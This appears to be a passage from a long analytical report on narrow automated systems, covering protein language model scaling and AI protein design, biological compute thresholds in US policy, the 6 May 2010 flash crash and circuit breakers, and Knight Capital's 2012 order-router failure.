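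ProteinGym, a widely used benchmark, compares such predictions with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. In a 2025 essay, the computational biologist Pascal Notin, who helped to create ProteinGym, concluded from its results that protein language models had hit a scaling wall. In several families of models, performance levelled off at around one billion parameters and declined beyond about five billion. The leading methods also used the sequences of related proteins and the protein's three-dimensional shape. Even very simple methods of this sort beat models with billions of parameters.

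The decline in protein models' performance is stranger than the plateau, since a perfect Hex player doesn't get worse with more training. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirms the decline and attributes it to a gap between the probability a model assigns to a protein sequence and the protein's real fitness. Model size, training data and chance can all widen this gap. For example, a very large model could assign so much probability to the natural sequence that every mutation scores almost equally badly. Its ranking of the mutations would then be of little use to biologists, even though the model had improved at the task it was trained on.

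Other results suggest that this limit depends on how the models are trained. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* describes more than 300 models with between 3.5 million and 10.7 billion parameters. When trained on a standard database, one type of model showed diminishing returns and another began to memorise the data. Adding metagenomic sequences, which come from the mixed genetic material in samples such as soil or seawater, reduced both problems. Alex Rives, head of science at the research institute Biohub, similarly credits metagenomic data with starting a new scaling curve for its newer ESM models, according to the podcast Latent.Space, which interviewed him in 2026.

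More data of the ordinary kind may help too. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* describes models trained on yearly snapshots of one protein database from 2011 to 2024. They predicted protein function better as the database grew, though not every year, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. The full paper, *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025), adds that more complex biological tasks need more examples with measured results, which are much scarcer than raw sequences.

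Better design can also substitute for size. *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* reports that PoET-2, with 182 million parameters, outperforms models that are orders of magnitude larger. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it agrees with Notin's finding that the kind of information matters more than the number of parameters.

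OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found no plateau when it developed GPT-4b micro, a small protein model, with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. Larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, both at guessing sequences and on protein benchmarks. OpenAI also warned that tests done entirely on a computer are often of limited value for such models, because it is unclear whether a higher score means a model is more useful in practice. This is a fair criticism of most of the evidence for and against a plateau, although ProteinGym at least compares predictions with measurements from real experiments.

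Current evidence suggests that increasing model size alone stopped improving fitness prediction some time ago, while better data and additional kinds of information still help. Buying more chips alone is therefore unlikely to produce a much better fitness predictor, but this does not mean that computers' ability to work with proteins has stopped growing.

### General-purpose models design proteins

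In 2026 general-purpose models began to do work previously done by specialised protein programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of one such experiment in August, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026). Claude designed small proteins to attach to chosen target proteins, the way many medicines work. Two outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 (27 per cent) attached to their targets. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

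Claude did this by choosing and running existing specialised programs. Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that the real advance was letting someone direct these programs in ordinary language. People still supplied considerable expertise, since Anthropic's instructions to Claude contained about 30,000 tokens (roughly, words and parts of words) of advice on running a design project. The larger experiment used 12,500 hours on advanced AI chips, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000.

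OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reports that its general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences themselves, by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. According to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported 19 per cent.

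In a second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned parts of existing antibodies, an easier task because it started from a working protein. For one group of small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences still attached to their targets. On a computer benchmark in the report, RFdiffusion scored 27.8 per cent, GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower, and a newer, unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7 per cent.

The three laboratory success rates can't be compared directly, because the targets and the methods of selecting candidates differed. But they make it harder to use the ProteinGym plateau as a forecast. A narrow model can stop improving while a general-purpose model learns to combine it with other tools, or to do part of its task. The performance of the combined system then matters most, and it can keep rising after each specialised part has levelled off.

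### A lower threshold for biological models

Governments have used training compute as a warning sign because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report to the American government their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set better ones.

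The order does not explain the lower number, but the reason is probably that a biological model does not have to learn English or programming, so it can become good at biology with far less compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took the order's biological provisions as a sign that the White House considered the misuse of biology a major concern for AI safety. The order mentions the worry that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons.

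A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and a token in a protein is usually one amino acid. A model as large as the largest of the 300 mentioned above, trained on the most data used in that study, would need about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The reporting rule would therefore have applied only to unusually large biological models. The threshold was a reasonable way to find the most expensive projects but a poor way to rank models by ability, because on the ProteinGym evidence the unusually large models were not the best at predicting fitness. A small model with better information could have outperformed them without anyone having to report it to the government.

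The order also defined the models of concern as having broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, a description that fits language models much better than protein models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the biological threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before they give them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. The order covers models based on a classified test of their cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities, so there is no reason to expect a protein model to qualify. In a separate case, however, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

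Some biological safeguards survived because they apply to laboratories and suppliers rather than models. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2025 order renewed the rule that ties federal research funding to the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and the administration's AI Action Plan calls for enforcing it. This screening works the same way whether a design came from a small protein model, a chatbot or a person. The compute threshold in the European AI Act covers only general-purpose models, so a model that handles only proteins would probably fall outside it.

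### What a plateau means for harm

The objection that performance levels off is correct for Hex and largely correct for one way of building fitness predictors. It gives us less reason to worry that a familiar narrow system will suddenly become far more powerful when a company buys ten times as many chips. The gains in Hex were smooth throughout, so the developer of a similar system would see large improvements coming and could measure how much room for improvement remained.

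But a plateau in performance doesn't limit deployment, and a system that reaches its plateau with little computing power is easier to spread. When three hours on a gaming card are enough to train a perfect player, anyone with such a card can have one, and a firm that gains nothing from further training may spend the money on running more copies.

The Go results show that a program with a high average score can still have a dangerous flaw. Wide use gives attackers more reason to look for such a flaw, as it did for the writers of Windows worms. Further training may not remove it, since KataGo was extremely skilled and still lost. Using a variety of programs would help if they were different enough, but the Go programs shared the flaw even though separate teams built them.

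An investigator judging the risk from a narrow system would therefore want two curves. The usual one plots average performance against training compute, as Jones did. The other would plot the effort needed to find a way to make the system fail, as Tseng and colleagues began to do for Go. If the first curve is flat and the second is still low, more training of the same kind is unlikely to make the system safer, and the people who deploy it have to limit the damage by other means.

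## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the circuit breakers that followed

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour. Many of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use today date from this flash crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated it together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their preliminary findings, published twelve days after the crash, and their full findings of 30 September 2010.

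### Thirty-six minutes

The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall. Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

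At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which journalists soon identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had used human traders as well as programs, had taken price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts.

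Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try to hold little at any moment. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. They bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and prices fell faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but they were mostly reselling them to one another, so their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

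By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Stop Logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that Stop Logic acts when a chain of automatic orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points, or about half a per cent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does every morning. The price steadied immediately and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

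Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had started to recover. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices looked implausible, and many stopped at about the same time. Orders to sell then met "stub quotes", offers to buy at absurdly low prices that market makers posted only because they had to quote a price. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices were roughly back where they had started.

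### How volume fed the selling

The seller's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. That is usually sensible, but resale also creates volume. If one trader sells a contract to another, who sells it to a third, the volume is two contracts although only one has come onto the market.

Suppose that other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and that the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. In the first minute it sells 1,800. If long-term investors buy these and keep them, the volume rises to 21,800 and the program sells 1,962 in the next minute. Its sales then level off at about 1,978 a minute. But if each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within the minute, the volume rises to 38,000 and the program sells 3,420 in the second minute. That raises the volume to 54,200, so it sells 4,878 in the third.

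| Times each contract changes hands | Sold in minute 1 | Sold in minute 5 | Sold in minute 10 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,978 | 1,978 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 1,800 | 3,212 | 3,272 | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 1,800 | 7,371 | 11,724 | Just over 10 minutes |

If each contract the program sold changed hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), the program's sales would keep growing until the order ran out. None of this requires a malfunction. The program did what its owner had asked, and each high-frequency trader had a good reason to sell contracts quickly.

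The real feedback was milder than in the last row of the table. While the price was falling, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of 2,700 a minute. This was enough to do harm because the number of willing buyers was shrinking. A price limit or a minimum time for the whole order would have slowed the program as the market weakened.

### Disputes about the cause

The CFTC and SEC staff began their account of the crash with the large sale. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* summarises their firmest conclusion, that in a stressed market one large automated sale can set off extreme price movements, especially if the program sells regardless of price. Critics soon asked whether this sale was large enough to have that effect.

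CME, whose exchange had handled the order, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale. It considered the order a legitimate hedge in a market that was already falling. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders that would execute immediately, so it could not have pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, studied the seller's own trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

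The regulators' figures partly support the critics. During the fall, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, so the program accounted for less than half of their selling. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes after the pause, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. A sale of this kind was therefore dangerous only when buyers were scarce. It is fair to call the order a trigger, but a full explanation must include the disappearance of buyers.

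Kirilenko and colleagues tried to explain that disappearance using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up about a third of trading volume on the earlier days, but their combined holdings never went above roughly 4,000 contracts, and those of the slower market makers never exceeded 1,500. On 6 May, long-term sellers were selling about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers wanted. The high-frequency traders made the market look deep on ordinary days, but they had never been willing to hold close to 30,000 contracts.

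In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash" but made it worse. When only a few offers to buy remain at the best price, a fast program can take them before slower traders react, which pushes the price down to the next level. This slightly speeds up small price movements in a calm market, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining offers and makes it riskier for ordinary market makers to stay. In the final version, Kirilenko and colleagues put less emphasis on blame and find that the statistical pattern of high-frequency traders' buying and selling did not change during the crash, while that of market makers did.

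That finding counts against the popular idea that some trading programs malfunctioned. It doesn't show that the programs were harmless, because a strategy that is harmless on most days can be harmful when many long-term investors are selling. The paper also doesn't independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based part of that account on its first draft, and all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

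Other researchers looked for causes outside the large order. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of an unusually one-sided market in the hours before the crash, which fits CME's view that trouble was already building. Traders also blamed late and inconsistent price data, because a firm that cannot trust its prices has to stop buying. These data problems could explain why individual shares fell so far, but they explain the first minutes of the fall in the E-mini less well, because all E-mini trading happened on one exchange.

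In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, partly over his trading on the day of the crash. He had used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. On 6 May the program kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million a little above the market price and moved them more than 19,000 times. These orders made up between a fifth and nearly a third of all visible sell orders, so other traders would have seen more selling pressure than existed. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home confinement.

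Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many days when nothing dramatic happened, and he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. His fake orders may have discouraged some buyers in the preceding two hours, but they were more plausibly one of several things that weakened the market than the cause of the crash.

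### Halts for the whole market and bands for single shares

The United States had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, but the flash crash did not trigger them. They required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies, and the index fell a little over 9 per cent at worst. After 2:30 p.m. even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading.

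Since 2013 the exchanges have used the broader S&P 500 and lower thresholds. According to the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), all the exchanges measure the fall from the previous day's close and halt trading together. A fall of 7 per cent halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15. These two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close (Fortune, 2020). A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day at any hour. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 was down more than 8 per cent at its lowest, so the present rule would have halted the whole market.

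Single shares needed a different defence, because a share such as Accenture can fall to a cent without moving an index of 500 companies very far. In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, which came too late to prevent that trade. The limit-up limit-down system, which began replacing the rule in April 2013, prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the last five minutes.

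The band is 5 per cent either side of the reference price, a recent average, for most large companies. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can buy or sell it below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer to sell is $38 and nobody accepts it for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes and then holds an auction. The bands are usually 10 per cent for smaller companies and wider still for very cheap shares. Because the reference price moves with the market, a share can still fall a long way if it falls gradually enough for buyers to respond.

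### How the halts have performed

The bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. After heavy losses in China, the S&P 500 fell about 5 per cent within minutes of opening, which was too little to trigger a market-wide halt. But the SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, were the worst affected. One of the largest funds tracking the S&P 500 briefly fell 26 per cent, five times as far as the index.

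Traders normally keep the price of such a fund in line with the value of the shares it holds by buying the fund and selling the shares when the fund is too cheap. They could not do this safely while many of the shares had not yet opened or were paused. Each pause was reasonable on its own, but together they removed the information traders needed to price the funds. The bands did prevent trades at one cent. The exchanges later changed the auctions so that a share could reopen further from its previous price, which made a second pause less likely.

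The market-wide rule halted American trading four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. It had done so only once in the previous three decades, in 1997.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:36 a.m. | −9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | At the opening | −12.0 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2 per cent |

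*Market-wide stock trading halts 15 minutes after S&P 500 falls 7%* (Ponczek and Hajric, 2020) reported the first of these halts as it happened. Betty Liu, an NYSE executive, said afterwards in GZERO Media's *Betty Liu explains* that it "worked exactly as designed". Every exchange did stop and restart as planned, but it is less clear whether the halts calmed anybody. On 16 March, the index was down 8 per cent at the halt and 10 per cent soon after trading resumed (White, 2020, *Stocks continue sinking after halt in trading triggered by 10% plunge*).

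A pause helped more in the flash crash than in March 2020, largely because prices in 2010 had fallen for reasons that had little to do with the value of companies. The pause gave buyers time to notice that shares were underpriced. In March 2020 investors had learned that whole economies were closing, and a fifteen-minute halt did not change that. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) notes that Europe has no market-wide halts. European shares fell by about 11 per cent on 12 March, slightly more than American ones. One day proves little, but it suggests that the halts neither prevented nor caused most of the loss.

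The safeguard itself later caused a failure. On 3 June 2024 the system that publishes the price bands for NYSE shares developed a fault, which its operator linked to new software. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to have lost over 99 per cent of their value. Trading paused in about 40 securities, and NYSE cancelled the mistaken trades. Every exchange used the same source for the bands, so the fault affected them all.

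The S&P 500 fell 6 per cent on 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs. Its largest fall since then, 4.36 per cent, came on 5 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026). Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reports another steep fall on 20 November. All three closing falls were much larger than on an ordinary bad day, but below the 7 per cent threshold for a market-wide halt.

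South Korea has halted trading far more often. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down more than 8 per cent for a minute. Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) counted eleven halts in the country's history by June 2026, five of them that year. On 4 March, during the conflict in the Middle East, shares fell 12 per cent despite a halt, according to MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026). In July investors sold chip makers' shares over doubts about spending on AI, and the exchange halted trading on 28 July and again on 29 July, the eighth halt that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The year's tenth halt came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks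 suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

Korea also pauses trading in single shares by moving them into a two-minute auction. IANS's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports 29,357 of these pauses in the first half of 2026, against a previous record of 24,401 in early 2020. The exchange kept functioning, which was a partial success. But halts on two consecutive days did not resolve investors' disagreement about what chip makers were worth, and probably could not have.

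### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. If investors expect trading to stop, some will sell while they still can, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about the future, with and without a trading halt. The optimists in the model borrow money to buy more shares. This is safe only while they can sell, because during a halt they cannot reduce their debts as conditions change. When a halt becomes likely, they sell in advance, and the pessimists increasingly set the price.

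In an invented example of this effect, the index closed yesterday at 100, and trading stops if it falls to 93. After bad news, optimists think the index is worth 97 and pessimists think it is worth 92. Ordinary trading might settle at 94.5, which is too high for a halt. But if fear of a halt makes the optimists sell holdings they bought with borrowed money, the price moves towards 92 and crosses 93, causing a halt that happens only because investors expected it.

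In the model, as prices near the threshold, they swing more sharply, trading increases and large falls become more likely. Chen and colleagues report that real market data fit these predictions. In a 2017 version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang also find that the halt tends to lower share prices in general. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Chen works, the American halts of March 2020 led him to ask whether such frequent pauses made sense during a real economic shock.

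China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5 per cent fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on that first day. On 7 January it hit both again and closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that night. After each 15-minute halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them trading until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to its volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies a small group of shares that rose to their own daily price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those limits was six times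 as strong when the index was within 3 percentage points of a market-wide halt.

Other evidence suggests that investors do not rush to sell as a halt approaches. In a 2007 study of the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a price limit led to a short auction rather than a long closure, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found that prices did not speed up as they approached their limits, and tended to turn back. In the United States, the S&P 500 closed down 12 per cent on 16 March 2020 without reaching the 13 per cent threshold, and down 6 per cent in April 2025 without reaching the 7 per cent threshold. Three of the four halts in March 2020 also came within minutes of the opening, when investors had hardly any time to rush to sell.

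The main difficulty in measuring the magnet effect is that halts happen only on violent days, when prices would move fast near the threshold even without it. Researchers can rerun the same day without the halt only in a model. The Spanish and Chinese results are compatible if the effect depends on how long investors expect to be unable to trade. That would be a reason to keep pauses short, set thresholds well apart and end each pause with an auction. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering the halt by the size of price swings instead of at a fixed price, so that investors have no single price at which they expect trading to stop.

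### What kept the damage of 2010 bounded

Share values fell by nearly $1 trillion and recovered on 6 May 2010, and most investors who did not trade lost nothing. The five-second pause helped most directly, because it stopped high-frequency traders from reselling to one another and let slower buyers enter orders before the next trade, though probably nobody made a considered decision in that time. The reopening auction mattered at least as much, because it collected orders from many traders and found one price for all of them. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommend short pauses with organised reopenings rather than a tax on fast trading.

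Circumstances also helped the market recover. The order to sell was finite, and no bad news about companies justified the lower prices, so buyers had a reason to return. The recovery came almost an hour before the market closed. If the fall had happened at 3:55, the lowest prices might have become the day's official closing prices, which lenders and funds use to value what they hold.

The exchanges also reversed some of the damage afterwards by cancelling trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from the 2:40 level, but they let the others stand. An investor whose $40 share sold automatically for $15 got it back, whereas one whose share sold for $17 had to accept the loss. Many of the sellers were small investors with stop-loss orders, which limit losses by automatically selling a share once its price drops below a chosen level. A sale below true value transfers wealth from the seller to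 the buyer rather than causing a loss to the economy.

The sceptics in section two are therefore right that institutions contained this accident, but the narrowness of the selling program contributed little. The program could sell only one kind of futures contract, yet the disruption spread to hundreds of shares it never traded, mostly through other automated systems that each reacted sensibly to the prices they received. The rules that followed limit how far and how fast prices can move, but not how much one firm can lose at permitted prices, as Knight Capital's faulty software showed on 1 August 2012.

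## Knight Capital's faulty software of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs spent 45 minutes making share trades that no customer wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

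### A disused function on the eighth server

The program, SMARS, was an order router. It received a customer's order, known as the parent order, from Knight's other systems and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. For example, it might split an order for 1,000 shares into five child orders of 200.

The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg afterwards. After this change, Power Peg would have sent child orders without end if anything had switched it on.

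In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing the code gradually gave no protection, because no orders would use it until the scheme opened.

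On 1 August, seven servers handled these orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

The faulty function processed only 212 customer orders, but these led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, and about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight's loss on these positions was about four times its profit for 2011.

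### Unread e-mails and a repair that spread the fault

Some orders for the new scheme were meant for trading before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., these orders caused an internal system to send e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by including them in its monitoring.

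When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, so nobody could quickly work out where this one came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading.

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so new customer orders now triggered it there as well. The older version was safe only if no order carried the flag, so undoing the latest change, usually a sensible first response to a software fault, spread the problem. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the faulty orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

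### What the Market Access Rule required

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident, and its main requirements had applied to Knight for more than a year by August 2012. The rule requires a broker that trades directly on an exchange to have automatic checks that block an order before it leaves the firm if it would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control the checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

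To show why automatic checks are needed, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Some firms wanted to count only completed trades towards the limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can have many orders waiting on an exchange, and blocking new ones after the limit has been passed is too late. But it allowed firms to count only part of an order's value if reliable evidence shows that most such orders go unfilled.

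Knight had checks at several earlier points in its systems, but few that could catch a fault in the router itself.

| Control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Check for mistaken orders just before they reach the market | A price cap that did not apply to the 212 orders, and no comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Limit on the whole firm's capital that blocks further orders | Limits for some trading groups, which ignored orders still waiting to trade |
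| Limit on the account where the positions built up | A $2 million limit that had no connection to any automatic control |
| Monitoring of positions | A screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown | Available for certain strategies of one trading group, but not for the router |

Knight's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit. Comparing the router's input with its output would have stopped the fault even sooner than enforcing that limit. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, this check blocks any child order that would take the total above 1,000, and nobody has to decide how large a loss the firm can bear.

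Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

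By Perrow's later definition, Knight's failure was not a normal accident, because the firm had neglected ordinary precautions. The SEC thought a check by a second technician could have prevented it. The failure did, however, involve a forgotten function, a reused flag and a missed server, the sort of small faults whose combination Perrow thought nobody could foresee. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first case it brought under its market access rule.

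### A limit before each order or a halt after prices move

A pre-trade limit checks a firm's orders before they are sent, whereas an exchange halts trading only after prices have moved. Knight's average pace gives a rough idea of how much that earlier check matters. Its unwanted positions, long and short combined, reached $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute, and Knight lost about 7 per cent of their total value.

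| Orders stop after | Unwanted positions | Loss at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, at a $50 million limit | $50 million | $3.5 million |
| 2 minutes | $296 million | $20 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These figures are based on a steady pace, but the failed repair probably made the later minutes worse. Smaller positions would also have been easier to sell without moving the price, so an early stop might have saved even more than the table shows.

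Price halts were poorly suited to this fault. The single-share pauses introduced after the flash crash, still in use in August 2012, took effect only when a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, but a move spread over 45 minutes would not necessarily have triggered a pause. If one stock had been paused, the router could still have traded the other 153, while all other investors would have been unable to trade the paused stock.

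A firm that handles a tenth of the market needs a high overall pre-trade limit for its ordinary business, and a high limit lets a fault run for longer. Separate limits for each program and account help, but they may block legitimate orders on a busy day. A firm's limits also may not be triggered by a danger that comes from many firms together. The large sale that set off the flash crash was intentional, and each high-frequency trader's holdings were modest. Firm-level kill switches can even make such a crash worse, as the simultaneous shutdowns of 6 May 2010 did. Markets therefore need trading halts for dangers that involve many firms, as well as limits for one firm's mistakes.

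### Why the firm fell and the market did not

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a rival, Getco.

The market did much better than Knight, partly because other brokers used other routers and could trade normally. Knight's purchases and short sales also nearly balanced, so they distorted the prices of particular companies without pushing the whole market far in either direction. Other investors gained much of what Knight lost. The SEC notes that the trades gave some investors better prices than they would otherwise have had, and others worse ones.

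The Knight case partly supports the claim that the harm from narrow systems stays bounded. The router could only trade shares, the damage stayed within the share market, and Knight's owners and rescuers bore most of the loss. But the router's narrowness did not limit the size of the loss, which was ruinous because Knight had set no limit on how much of the firm's capital the router could commit. Power Peg would have kept sending orders for as long as it had customer orders to work on and a connection to the market, and another 45 minutes at the same pace would have doubled Knight's positions.

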